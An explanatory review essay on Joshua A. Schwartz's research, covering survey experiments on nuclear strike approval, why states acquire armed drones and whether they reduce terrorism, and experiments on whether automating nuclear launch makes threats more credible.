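# Joshua A. Schwartz's research on drones, public opinion and military AI

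## Who Schwartz is and how he measures public opinion

Joshua A. Schwartz is a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh who studies military technology and the use of force. He has written about armed drones (uncrewed aircraft that can carry and fire weapons), nuclear and chemical weapons and, in a 2026 article with the political scientist Michael C. Horowitz, nuclear threats that rely on an automated launch system. Some of this work uses records of what countries have done, and some uses surveys of what people say they would approve of. Anyone who uses it in debates about military AI has to keep the two apart, because explaining why a government buys drones takes different evidence from finding out what Americans would accept.

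Schwartz earned his doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania in 2022 and then held a joint fellowship at MIT and the Harvard Kennedy School, according to the MIT Security Studies Program. In September 2023, *Exciting Arrivals* (Marcellus, 2023) introduced him as a new assistant professor at the Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy & Technology, which works on technologies that are changing international security.

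In a Carnegie Mellon University faculty profile, Schwartz divided his research into three strands: how military technology spreads, what determines public opinion on the use of force, and when force is effective. He studies the spread of technology with data on countries over time, as in his work on which states acquire armed drones, and public opinion with survey experiments. He uses both methods to study effectiveness. His study of drones and terrorism compares 18 countries, and his study of automated nuclear threats presents scenarios to survey respondents.

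Schwartz studies drones and public opinion but appears not to have surveyed the public about drones. Neither his curriculum vitae of late 2020 nor the new papers he announced on Bluesky between July 2025 and March 2026 include a survey experiment on drone strikes or on conventional autonomous weapons, meaning non-nuclear weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Other researchers have run surveys on those subjects.

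### A survey experiment, step by step

A survey experiment works much like a drug trial. The researcher writes several versions of a short scenario, called treatments, that differ in only one detail. Software then gives each respondent one version at random. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so the researcher can attribute a difference in their answers to the detail that changed.

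Schwartz (2024) used this method in *When Foreign Countries Push the Button*, published in *International Security*. The article addresses a long dispute over whether a norm, or even a taboo, against nuclear weapons restrains their use. Scholars such as Nina Tannenwald hold that it does. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino have cast doubt on this with experiments in which the attacker was always the United States, and a majority of Americans approved of a nuclear strike when it brought a military advantage or saved American soldiers. Schwartz wanted to know what happens when another country attacks, partly because American officials had long expected a furious reaction abroad. In the 1950s Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that using nuclear weapons over Berlin "would surely cost us our allies".

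So he took two scenarios from the earlier experiments and changed the attacker. One is a mock news report about a nuclear strike on the Islamic State's underground atomic weapons laboratory, in which 1,000 civilians die unintentionally. The original headline referred to a "U.S." strike; some of his respondents read "French", "Russian" or "Pakistani" instead. In the other scenario, the United States or Israel is at war with Iran and has already destroyed its nuclear facilities and air force, but Iran will not surrender. The attacker is considering a nuclear strike on a city that would deliberately kill about 100,000 civilians, to end the war before more of its own troops die.

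Schwartz ran four experiments in 2021, three in the United States and one in India. The survey company Lucid recruited the respondents online. They rated their approval on a six-point scale, which he reduced to approve or disapprove.

| Respondents | Scenario | Share approving, by attacker |
|---|---|---|
| About 800 Americans (June) | Nuclear strike on the laboratory | United States 53.8%, France 54.3%, Pakistan about 44%, Russia about 40% |
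| About 900 Americans (July) | Nuclear strike on an Iranian city | United States 53.7%, Israel 48.9% |
| Over 650 Indians (September) | Nuclear strike on the laboratory | India 55.7%, United States 54.5%, Pakistan over one third |
| Over 900 Americans (December) | Nuclear or conventional strike on the laboratory | Nuclear: United States 62.9%, Russia about 47%. Conventional: United States 72.8%, Russia about 49% |

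### Why the attacker's identity matters

Americans were 14 percentage points less likely to approve of a nuclear strike by Russia than of one by the United States, and 10 points less likely to approve of one by Pakistan, even though each strike destroyed the same kind of target and killed the same number of people. The target was a terrorist group with an atomic weapons laboratory, which would threaten Americans no matter which country bombed it. Schwartz found no statistically significant drop in approval, compared with a strike by the respondents' own government, when the attacker was France, Israel or (among Indians) the United States.

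His explanation combines in-group bias, the tendency to judge members of one's own group more kindly than outsiders, with virtuous violence theory, which the psychologists Tage Rai and Alan Fiske developed. The theory holds that people mostly support violence because they think it morally right, and that they tend to think it right when it protects a relationship they value, as when a parent fights off an armed intruder. Schwartz argues that citizens count allies and close partners as part of their own group, and so judge their violence more kindly than that of other countries. In his data, 89% of those who thought the strike on the laboratory ethical approved of it, against 17% of those who thought it unethical. He concedes that this does not show whether the moral judgment or the approval comes first, since people may decide that they like a strike and then call it ethical. The design also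 cannot separate the things that make a country an ally, such as shared interests, a similar form of government or ethnicity.

The part of the theory about allies deserves more caution than the part about rivals. Schwartz preregistered his hypotheses, meaning he publicly recorded them before collecting data. He predicted that respondents would approve less of an ally's strike than of one by their own government. The data did not support this, and he built the published argument around the result, as he discloses in the article. Because he fitted this explanation to the result afterwards, it has not passed the test that a correct prediction passes. He made his prediction about countries outside the group in advance, and the data supported it.

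About 200 people read each version of the laboratory scenario, so the margin of error on a difference between two attackers is roughly ten points in either direction. The half-point gap between France and the United States could therefore hide a real gap of several points. In the Iran experiment, approval was 4.8 points lower for Israel, but with about 450 respondents per country, the margin of error is six or seven points. Schwartz also varied whether the attacking country's leader was a man or a woman in that experiment. The differences between the two countries were larger when the leaders were women, a pattern he leaves for later research. The three comparisons make a large penalty for allies unlikely, but they don't rule out a small one.

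Schwartz takes the high level of approval for nuclear use as strong evidence against a taboo. If a taboo means that people find nuclear use unthinkable, he is surely right, because about two fifths of Americans approved even when Russia or Pakistan struck the laboratory. The exact level is less stable, since approval of the same American strike on the same laboratory was 54% in June and 63% in December. Chance could largely explain that difference, but it is still a reason not to quote either figure as the definitive American view.

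Measured support also depends on the choices respondents are given. In the Iran experiment, 53.7% approved of an American strike if the government decided on one, but only 40.1% preferred it to continuing the ground war, and about a third preferred it to pulling all soldiers out. Schwartz argues that approval is more relevant to policy, because leaders probably care more about how the public reacts to a decision than about what it would have chosen beforehand. That is reasonable for a leader who has already decided, but the lower figures seem at least as relevant to one who is still choosing.

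Schwartz designed the December experiment to check whether Americans penalize Russia for using nuclear weapons or for using force at all. The penalty was 16 points for a nuclear strike and 23.5 for a conventional one, not a significant difference, so he concludes that Americans approve less of force when Russia uses it. But approval of an American strike was ten points higher when the weapon was conventional, so some reluctance about nuclear weapons seems to remain, though it is weaker than a taboo.

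### Do leaders listen?

This research is of limited interest unless governments respond to public opinion. The best-known test of whether they do is an experiment on politicians, reported by Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019) in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*. They asked current and former members of the Israeli parliament to imagine that armed terrorists had come through a tunnel near the Lebanese border and that some had escaped back into Lebanon, then asked whether Israel should attack the terrorists' bases. Half of the politicians, chosen at random, read that more than 75% of voters wanted an attack, and the other half read that more than 75% opposed one. Those who read that the public was in favour were more willing to use force. The politicians also expected serious consequences for a government that defied public opinion.

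The sample was small and somewhat skewed. According to the study's supplementary information, 87 of the 288 politicians the researchers contacted took part, about three quarters of the participants were no longer in parliament, and left-wing parties were overrepresented. Schwartz also cites Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia's 2022 experiment on members of the British parliament as evidence that policymakers respond to public opinion.

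Unlike those two experiments, *Atomic Responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) deals with nuclear weapons. British parliamentarians and American and British officials were given scenarios in which public support for a nuclear strike varied. According to Herzog, a co-author, high support made them notably more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that has none. The effect was weaker when the enemy had already used nuclear weapons.

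Public opinion can influence leaders who don't think like the public. Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, compared ordinary Americans with military officers and strategists and found the professionals significantly more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz relies on Joshua Kertzer's review of 162 paired experiments, in which over 98% of the effects ran in the same direction among elites and the public. These findings are compatible because leaders may start from a much lower level of support and still shift in the same direction as the public when a detail of the scenario changes. If so, the gap Schwartz found between allies and rivals may well apply to people in office, but his approval percentages probably do not.

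Leaders also have to guess what the public thinks, and they can guess wrong. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, drew on surveys from 2004 to 2024 and found that American foreign policy elites systematically overestimated how inward-looking the public was. Schwartz makes a related point about nuclear weapons, that if officials still believe allied publics would be appalled, the belief may restrain them even if it is false.

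### Would people answer the same way in a crisis?

One objection to experiments like these is that people's answers to a made-up scenario may not predict what they would feel or do in an actual crisis, since they risk nothing by approving of a nuclear strike in an online survey. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery have made a version of this objection. They consider the scenarios that Schwartz borrowed fairly unrealistic, and they criticize the practice of offering respondents only a nuclear strike or a costly ground war.

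Schwartz replies that only one country has ever used nuclear weapons, so there are too few real cases to show how people react to a foreign strike. He argues that the scenarios involve plausible enemies and that a norm's strength can be tested only when breaking it offers some benefit. He cites the norm against torture, which looked solid in the United States until the attacks of 11 September 2001 gave officials a reason to break it. To address the complaint about limited choices, he also added the option of withdrawing from Iran.

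These replies justify using the method, but the percentages are still not forecasts. Neither of his scenarios involves an enemy that could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and Schwartz expects support to be lower against one that could. Other experiments he reviews found that support falls when respondents read vivid accounts of what a nuclear attack does to civilians, or when political leaders speak out against it. A real crisis would probably bring some of both. The comparison between attackers is more reliable, because every group in an experiment answers under the same artificial conditions.

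A narrower worry is that people hide their real views, which Schwartz and two co-authors tested in *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons* (Blair, Chu and Schwartz, 2021). They used list experiments, in which respondents say how many items on a list they support without saying which ones, so nobody has to admit to an unpopular opinion. They found that between 10% and 17% of Americans misreport their view of chemical weapons use when asked directly, but found no comparable concealment about nuclear weapons.

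## Why states acquire armed drones and whether drones reduce terrorism

To study how armed drones spread, Horowitz, Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, assembled data on countries from 1994 to 2019. In *Who's prone to drone?* (2022), they used the data to examine which countries pursue armed drones and which obtain them.

A state can pursue armed drones for years before obtaining them. *States operating armed MALE drones*, a list that the British campaign group Drone Wars UK updated in November 2026, covers medium-altitude, long-endurance drones, which are large, reusable aircraft such as the American Reaper. According to the list, India spent more than a decade developing its own armed drone, gave up in January 2024 and signed a contract for American ones that October, with deliveries expected in 2029. Whether a state pursues armed drones depends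 mostly on what its government wants, but obtaining them also takes money, engineering skill or a willing seller.

Horowitz and colleagues tested three explanations. The most obvious is security, since a country that faces terrorism or a hostile neighbour has a use for armed drones. The second is regime type. Elected leaders may want drones to avoid military deaths that would lose them votes, and autocrats may want a weapon that requires them to trust few people. The third is the status that advanced weapons bring. Drone Wars UK suspects that status motivated Kazakhstan, which has had two Chinese drones since 2017 that may not be operational.

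The researchers found that security threats only partly explained why states pursued armed drones. States seeking status were also more likely to pursue them. Regime type made no significant difference from 1994 to 2010, but from 2011 to 2019 non-democracies were significantly more likely both to pursue and to obtain armed drones. An earlier study, *Droning On* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz 2017), found that democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drone programmes. Conclusions about regime type evidently depend on which years researchers include and how they classify governments.

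### How China's exports changed the pattern

Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann attribute the change after 2010 to supply. They explain the mechanism in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (2020), a *Foreign Affairs* article that Al Majalla republished. By their count, only three countries had armed drones before 2011: the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel. The United States made the most advanced ones but sold very few, largely because of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement from 1987. Its members mostly refrain from exporting systems that can carry more than 500 kilograms further than 300 kilometres. The agreement was meant to stop the spread of missiles for weapons of mass destruction, but it also covered large drones.

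China is not a member, though it says it follows the guidelines and claims that its export models fall just below the limits. It also attaches fewer conditions to its sales than the United States does. American policy from 2015 required buyers to respect international law and not to use drones for unlawful force against their own people, and Washington could cut off spare parts and ammunition if they did. A ruler who planned to use drones against opponents at home would find the Chinese offer more attractive.

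The sales figures fit this account. Of the 18 countries that obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019, 11 bought them from China, and nine of those 11 were non-democracies when they first acquired them. The United States exported armed drones only to France. Non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones in those years.

That ratio depends on a small number of democratic buyers. At least three of the 18 were democracies (France and two of China's customers), and one more or one fewer could change the ratio considerably. The result on pursuit also doesn't quite fit the supply explanation. If China merely made drones easier to get, the main change should have been in who obtained them, yet non-democracies also became more likely to pursue them. Perhaps governments start looking for a weapon once they know somebody will sell it. Or demand may have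 risen as well, since Iraq and Egypt both bought Chinese drones while fighting the Islamic State. Supply still explains the difference between regimes more convincingly, because China's terms suited non-democracies in particular.

### Why earlier precision weapons spread slowly

Other advanced weapons have spread much more slowly. In *To compete or strategically retreat?*, Horowitz and Schwartz (2025) studied the reconnaissance strike complex, which combines sensors that find a target, aircraft or submarines that carry weapons towards it, and munitions accurate enough to hit it. The United States used it to rout Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Few other states rushed to copy it, although prominent theories of international politics would have predicted that they would.

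Horowitz and Schwartz tracked eight components of military capability from 1980 to 2017: ballistic missiles, cruise missiles, bombers, fighter aircraft, submarines, satellites, surveillance assets and precision-guided munitions. They found an inverted-U relationship, in which states with moderately capable rivals had more than twice the capabilities of states with very weak or very strong ones. They argue that a state has little reason to invest against a weak rival, can win an arms race against a moderate one, and does better to spend its money on something else when its rival is far stronger. Mohammad Ali Jafari, who commanded Iran's Revolutionary Guards from 2007 to 2019, explained Iran's asymmetric strategy in the same way. But Iran has also been under arms embargoes, so it is hard to tell whether it chose not to compete or was unable to.

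The practical barriers were high too. According to Horowitz and Schwartz (2024) in *Stealth and Scale*, a military needed several technologies at once, many of them were very expensive, and only well-trained forces could make them work together. The buyer of an armed drone gets the sensor, aircraft and munition in one package, often with training. This probably explains much of the difference in speed, but it doesn't guarantee that the buyer can use the drones. Drone Wars UK notes that Jordan put its six Chinese drones up for sale after finding their performance disappointing, and that by 2019 Iraq seemed to have only one in working order.

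### Drone proliferation since 2019

The acquisition data end just before Turkey came to dominate the market. Drone Wars UK's list of November 2026 has 54 states with large armed drones, although a few entries, such as Somalia's, are uncertain. Since the start of 2021, 24 countries have acquired their first armed drones from Turkey. The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists 69 sales of armed drones by Turkey, China and the United States between 2018 and September 2023. Turkey made 65% of them, China 26% and the United States 8%.

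In 2020 Horowitz and colleagues expected non-democracies to lose some of their advantage, mainly because the Trump administration had just reinterpreted the missile agreement to allow more American exports. The United States has exported few armed drones since then. Turkey may have narrowed the gap, as it appears willing to sell to almost anyone, according to Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025). Its customers include Poland, Romania and Croatia as well as the military governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger. If unequal access caused the gap between democracies and non-democracies, Turkey's willingness to sell to both should shrink it. Repeating the 2022 analysis with data from the 2020s would be a good test of the supply explanation.

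Cheap drones have brought an even bigger change. Drone Wars UK's count excludes one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves on impact, but Russia has fired thousands of Iranian-designed ones at Ukraine. Horowitz and Schwartz use the term "precise mass" for weapons that are accurate and cheap enough to use in very large numbers. They calculate that Iran's Shahed drones are worth launching even if only 10% or 20% get through, partly because the missiles that shoot them down often cost many times more. In late 2024 they put Ukraine's production capacity at four million drones a year, and Matlack and Gill (2026) expect it to produce seven million in 2026.

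Non-state groups have armed drones too, and the number that had carried out at least one drone attack rose from six in 2018 to 91 in 2023, according to Vision of Humanity's *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict*. In an article described in CSET's *What Drones Can—and Cannot—Do on the Battlefield* (2025), Schwartz, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn treated recent Ukrainian and Israeli operations with low-cost, AI-enabled drones as a turning point in warfare. When almost anyone can get some kind of armed drone, owning one is a much weaker sign of a country's power than it was in 2010.

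### Do armed drones reduce terrorism?

Many governments buy drones to fight terrorists, and researchers disagree about whether this works. Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) set out both sides in *Do armed drones reduce terrorism?*, an article for *The Washington Post*. Pessimists argue that strikes kill and terrify civilians, some of whom then help or join terrorist groups. They also argue that killing leaders puts younger, less disciplined militants in charge, who are more inclined to attack civilians. Optimists reply that strikes remove people with rare skills, such as bomb-makers, and that fear of drones makes the rest close training camps, avoid communicating and distrust recruits.

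Most of the evidence came from the American campaign in Pakistan and was mixed. Johnston and Sarbahi (2016), in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, found that strikes reduced terrorism, while Gartzke and Walsh (2022), in *The drawbacks of drones*, found that strikes that killed militants led to more attacks on civilians in cities. Some of the disagreement may be about how long the effects last. Mitt Regan, a legal scholar who reviewed the research, concluded that strikes reduced nearby attacks for up to four weeks, and for longer only if more strikes followed. He also found that strikes caused resentment, but he found no good evidence that this brought terrorist groups more recruits.

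Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2022), in *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?*, looked beyond Pakistan and the short term. They used the Global Terrorism Database to count terrorist attacks and deaths each year from 2001 to 2019 in 18 countries that owned armed drones, 11 of which had carried out strikes, and compared the years before and after each country acquired drones. Their main estimate is that acquiring drones led to about six fewer attacks and 31 fewer deaths a year, reductions of 35% and 75%. These figures imply a starting point of about 17 attacks and 41 deaths a year, far below the worst years in Iraq or Nigeria.

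The *Foreign Affairs* article includes 18 new owners of armed drones after 2010 and three earlier ones, or 21 in all, but the terrorism study includes only 18 altogether. Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025), in *Comparative public attitudes about drone strikes*, summarize the study's table of owners as the same three pioneers and 15 more countries by 2016. An earlier cut-off might therefore explain the three missing countries, since France, for example, armed its drones only in late 2019. However, Schwartz and Fuhrmann describe their 18 as every country that had fielded armed drones to date, so the discrepancy remains unexplained.

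### How the comparison works

A plain before-and-after comparison would be misleading, because terrorism rises and falls for many reasons. Schwartz and colleagues used several statistical methods, among them two-way fixed effects. This method gives every country its own baseline, which removes lasting differences such as the one between Britain and Pakistan. It also gives every year its own adjustment, which removes changes that affect all the countries at once. In its basic form, the model is:

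attacks = country baseline + year adjustment + β × (1 if the country has drones, 0 if not) + other factors + error

The estimate of interest, β, is the change in attacks associated with having drones. The other factors include regime type, civil war, income per person, American counterterrorism aid and terrorism in neighbouring countries.

The method can give wrong results when countries acquire drones at different times and the effect of drones changes over time. For example, two imaginary countries might each suffer 20 attacks a year, and drones might prevent one attack in the first year of ownership and five in the second.

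| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (drones from year 2) | 20 | 19 | 15 |
| Country B (drones from year 3) | 20 | 20 | 19 |

Between years 1 and 2, A gets drones and B does not, and A's attacks fall by one more than B's. This comparison is sound because, as *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) explains, countries that have not yet adopted are suitable comparisons as long as the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel paths. Between years 2 and 3, the model also compares B with A. B's attacks fall by one and A's fall by four, so B seems to have done worse by three. Averaging −1 and +3, the model estimates that drones cause one extra attack a year, although drones prevented attacks in both countries. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) calls comparisons like the second one "forbidden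 comparisons".

The error can also make drones look more effective than they are. If drones prevented five attacks in the first year and only one in the second, the same calculation would give seven fewer attacks a year, almost twice the true average. Regan's four-week finding makes it plausible that the effects fade, at least where strikes stop.

Schwartz and colleagues' data look vulnerable to this problem. All 18 countries eventually acquired drones, so none can serve as a comparison without drones throughout, and if the last one adopted in 2016, every comparison after that year is between existing owners. *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018) shows that the model is most likely to give negative weight to early adopters and to years when many countries have adopted, reversing the sign of their effects in the estimate. The early adopters here are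 the United States, Israel and Britain.

The distortion can be substantial. In *Simple Diagnostics for Two-Way Fixed Effects* (2021), a study of the abolition of primary school fees, about 26% of the observations from countries that had abolished fees received negative weight. Researchers can check for this distortion by dropping the final years or keeping only a fixed number of years after each adoption. Neither the abstract of the terrorism study nor the *Post* article mentions a method designed for staggered adoption, so readers can't tell from the headline figures alone whether the estimates are distorted in this way.

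### Other reasons for caution

The acquisition study found that security threats such as terrorism were among the reasons countries acquire armed drones, so many countries probably bought them when terrorism was unusually bad, and it might have subsided anyway. Iraq, for example, received its first armed drones at the start of 2015, during its war with the Islamic State. British drones had already been operating there against the group for several months. Adjusting for each country's baseline and for the year cannot separate the effect of Iraq's drones from that of the rest of the war, though the control for civil war may help. If governments buy drones when they expect terrorism to get worse, however, the bias could make drones look less effective than they are.

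The authors acknowledge that their figures "fluctuate based on various modeling choices", and say they are more confident that drones reduce terrorism than about the amount. They are right to be more confident about the direction, but countries did not adopt drones at random, so the direction is somewhat uncertain too. It is also unclear how drones would reduce terrorism, since seven of the 18 countries had never carried out a strike. In those countries, drones could have worked only through surveillance or fear. *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, a study of one US programme, suggests that fear can be powerful, because it attributes much of the drop in violence to insurgents' efforts to avoid being targeted. But those insurgents had seen real strikes, so the finding may not apply to countries that had never carried one out.

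The study also measures terrorism only in countries that own drones. American strikes could make Yemen more violent without affecting the result, because Yemen is not one of the 18. The outcome also excludes people killed by the strikes themselves, which matters because Schwartz and Fuhrmann think their findings strengthen the case that the benefits of drones exceed the drawbacks. They cite data suggesting that American strikes have killed up to 2,220 civilians since 2010. Newer owners often use drones at home. Drone Wars UK's *Proliferation of armed drones continues apace resulting in numerous civilian casualties* reports that 15 countries had carried out strikes inside their own borders and 12 had done so abroad. One Nigerian strike in December 2023 killed at least 85 civilians at a religious festival, more than twice the number of deaths that drones prevent in a year according to the study's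 main estimate.

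## Whether automation makes nuclear threats more believable

A person usually flies an armed drone and decides when it fires. In *Delegating Destruction*, published in *International Organization*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked whether a state could make its nuclear threats more effective by letting a computer decide when to carry them out.

The research starts from an old problem, which is that nuclear threats are often hard to believe. Nuclear weapons can inflict more pain than any country could bear, so they ought to be ideal for coercion, the use of threats to stop another state from acting or to make it change course. But many nuclear powers have a second-strike capability, meaning they could absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Attacking such a country would be close to suicide, so its leaders have good reason to think that a state threatening them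 is bluffing. Allies have the same doubt about promises of protection. The French president Charles de Gaulle questioned whether the United States would trade New York for Paris.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who has written about drones with Schwartz, conclude that nuclear threats rarely work except in self-defence. Sceptics like them point to the Kargil War of 1999, when Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir and hoped in vain that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result. The economist Thomas Schelling was more optimistic. He argued that a state that cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose can still raise the risk that one will start. He compared this to two climbers roped together. Neither would believe the other's threat to jump, but if one moves closer to the edge, the other may give in for fear of an accident.

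### How a computer could remove the chance to relent

Schwartz and Horowitz explain their answer with the game of chicken. Two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. If neither swerves, both may die. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, that driver can no longer swerve, so the other must swerve to avoid a crash.

Scholars have suggested that a leader could do something similar in a nuclear crisis by putting missiles on hair-trigger alert, giving junior commanders the authority to launch, or making the threat in public so that backing down would be embarrassing. All of these raise the risk of nuclear war, but somebody still has to decide to launch, and that person may have second thoughts. An automated nuclear launch system would go further because, once switched on, it can launch without another human decision. A computer does not take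 retaliation into account unless it is programmed to, so the target could no longer count on the leader's fear of the consequences to prevent a launch.

The theory has two parts, which the experiments measure separately. Credibility is how likely the target thinks it is that the other side will carry out the threat. Effectiveness is how far the threat makes the target willing to back down. A simple inequality, which is not in the article but fits its argument, connects them. The target should cross the red line (do the thing that the other state says will trigger its response) only if

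B > (p₁ − p₀) × D

Here B is what the target gains by crossing the line and D is the damage from a nuclear strike. The chance of a strike is p₁ if the target crosses the line and p₀ if it does not. When a leader seems likely to back down, p₁ is small and the target crosses the line. Automation is supposed to make p₁ larger.

Schwartz and Horowitz preregistered a prediction that automation would make a threat both more credible and more effective. They also expected drawbacks for the state making the threat, because people in the target country would feel more threatened, want more military spending, become less willing to give up their own nuclear weapons and expect more accidents.

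### The Soviet Dead Hand

The Soviet Union came close to building such a system during the Cold War. After someone activated Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, it monitored radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether its communications link to the leadership still worked. If not, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

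*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) notes disagreement about how the system worked and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it. In most accounts, it would also have fired communication rockets to transmit the launch order. It may still be active in some form, and the online national security magazine War on the Rocks mentions media reports that it now uses AI.

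Dead Hand is good evidence that a government will automate part of a nuclear decision, but weaker evidence for the theory. It left the final step to a person and took no control away from leaders who were alive and could be reached, so a Soviet leader who lost his nerve in a crisis could still have backed down. It was also meant to guarantee retaliation after a nuclear attack, a kind of threat that even sceptics find believable. Schwartz and Horowitz ask whether automation could help a state that is trying to take something, and there is no historical example of that.

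### An invasion of Estonia

They therefore used survey experiments with a scenario set in 2030. In it, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

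In the non-automated treatment, respondents read that Putin would make the final decision. In the automated treatment, he has announced that Russia's AI systems will launch a nuclear weapon automatically if its early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft, and respondents read that a computer would make the final decision. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on.

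Schwartz and Horowitz then measured credibility by asking respondents to estimate the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the red line. To measure effectiveness, they asked how strongly respondents would support or oppose Britain crossing the line with its allies.

The researchers ran this experiment three times. In Study 1, about 400 members of the British public read each version. For Study 2, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about who makes the final decision, since a real system might well include a way for people to override it. Study 3 used this softer wording with Members of Parliament recruited by the polling company YouGov. Because there were so few MPs, each read both versions, in random order. An earlier draft, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), adds that respondents first read and answered questions about a vaguer warning from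 Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons.

The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the non-automated one.

| | Study 1: 800 UK citizens, September 2023 | Study 2: about 1,060 UK citizens, February 2024 | Study 3: 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the red line | 12.3 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
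| Support for crossing the red line | Significantly lower; 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |
| Feeling threatened by Russia, support for military spending, opposition to nuclear disarmament | No significant difference | No difference reported | Not asked |

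### What changed among the public

The effect on credibility is the most solid result because it appeared in both public samples. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an article for a wider audience, reports an effect of over 13 points among more than 1,000 citizens. That sample size matches Study 2, so the figure probably comes from that study, and its softer wording probably did not weaken the effect. The effect also did not depend consistently on how hawkish respondents were or how much they thought they knew about AI.

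The evidence on backing down is weaker. In Study 1, strong opposition to crossing the red line nearly doubled, rising by nine points, but support for crossing it differed by only about five points, from 42% to 47%, across the versions respondents read. Some of the extra strong opponents must therefore have been people who would not have supported crossing the line anyway. In Study 2, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

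A more basic difficulty is that automation in Study 1 also raised respondents' estimate of the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake even if NATO did not cross the red line, which is roughly p₀ in the inequality above. That estimate rose by over 13 points, and the estimate for p₁ rose by 12.3. The gap between the two hardly changed, so on average respondents thought that automation made the whole situation more dangerous, but not that it made crossing the line any riskier compared with holding back.

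Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could itself persuade a target to back down, which is close to Schelling's idea about the climbers. That works if backing down ends the danger. In this scenario, though, the system would stay on even if NATO kept its aircraft on the ground, and a false alarm could still trigger it. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was an error. An automated launch system would have no officer to make that judgment. Respondents may have wanted to get out of the crisis as fast as possible, which would explain why more of them opposed a strike. But that differs from the steering wheel example, because the driver who throws the wheel away wants the other driver to believe that swerving is safe.

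Another result in the draft suggests the same thing. In Study 1, perceived credibility statistically accounted for just over a quarter of automation's effect on backing down. This estimate is rough because the researchers did not vary credibility independently of everything else, but it leaves plenty of room for other explanations.

Automating the threat did not produce the expected backlash against Russia. Compared with respondents who read about the non-automated threat, those who read about the automated one did not feel significantly more threatened or show significantly more support for military spending or Britain's nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that these attitudes had little room to change, since respondents had just read about an invasion and a nuclear threat against their own country. Explicit nuclear threats did produce a backlash when compared with the vague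 warning. A state that has already decided to make an explicit nuclear threat might therefore provoke little additional public backlash abroad by automating it.

### Why did the MPs respond differently?

The MPs were less willing to cross the red line when a computer controlled the response, but they did not think a nuclear strike was any more likely. In the theory, by contrast, automation makes a threat more effective by making it more credible.

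The small sample probably doesn't explain the missing effect on credibility, because asking each MP about both versions makes the comparison much more precise than one between two separate groups of MPs. According to the draft, the same design detected a difference of only 3.6 points in credibility between the vague warning and the explicit non-automated threat. It would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the public's 12 points, unless MPs felt they should give the same answer twice. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research suggesting that this kind of pressure is usually small.

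The nine-point effect on backing down is less certain. Nine percent of 117 is ten or eleven people. The article gives a p-value of about 0.02, meaning that a difference this large would occur about one time in 50 if automation had no effect. That implies a margin of error of seven or eight points in either direction, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

The apparent importance of automation also depends on the measure. On the full seven-point scale, making the vague warning explicit moved MPs by 0.39 points and automating the explicit threat moved them by 0.18, so the wording mattered about twice as much as automation. But when the researchers counted only whether MPs supported crossing the line, automation accounted for about nine of the 13.3 points between the vague warning and the automated threat, so it seems to matter about twice as much as the wording.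 The draft describes the effects on the full scale as "quite moderate", which is a fairer summary than the nine-point figure alone.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the split result. First, MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in control, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a machine. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is safer to believe in God because wrongly disbelieving could bring an infinite loss. MPs might likewise accept the limited harm of backing down to avoid even an uncertain chance of nuclear war. Second, MPs may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters if they could point to an unprecedented automated threat.

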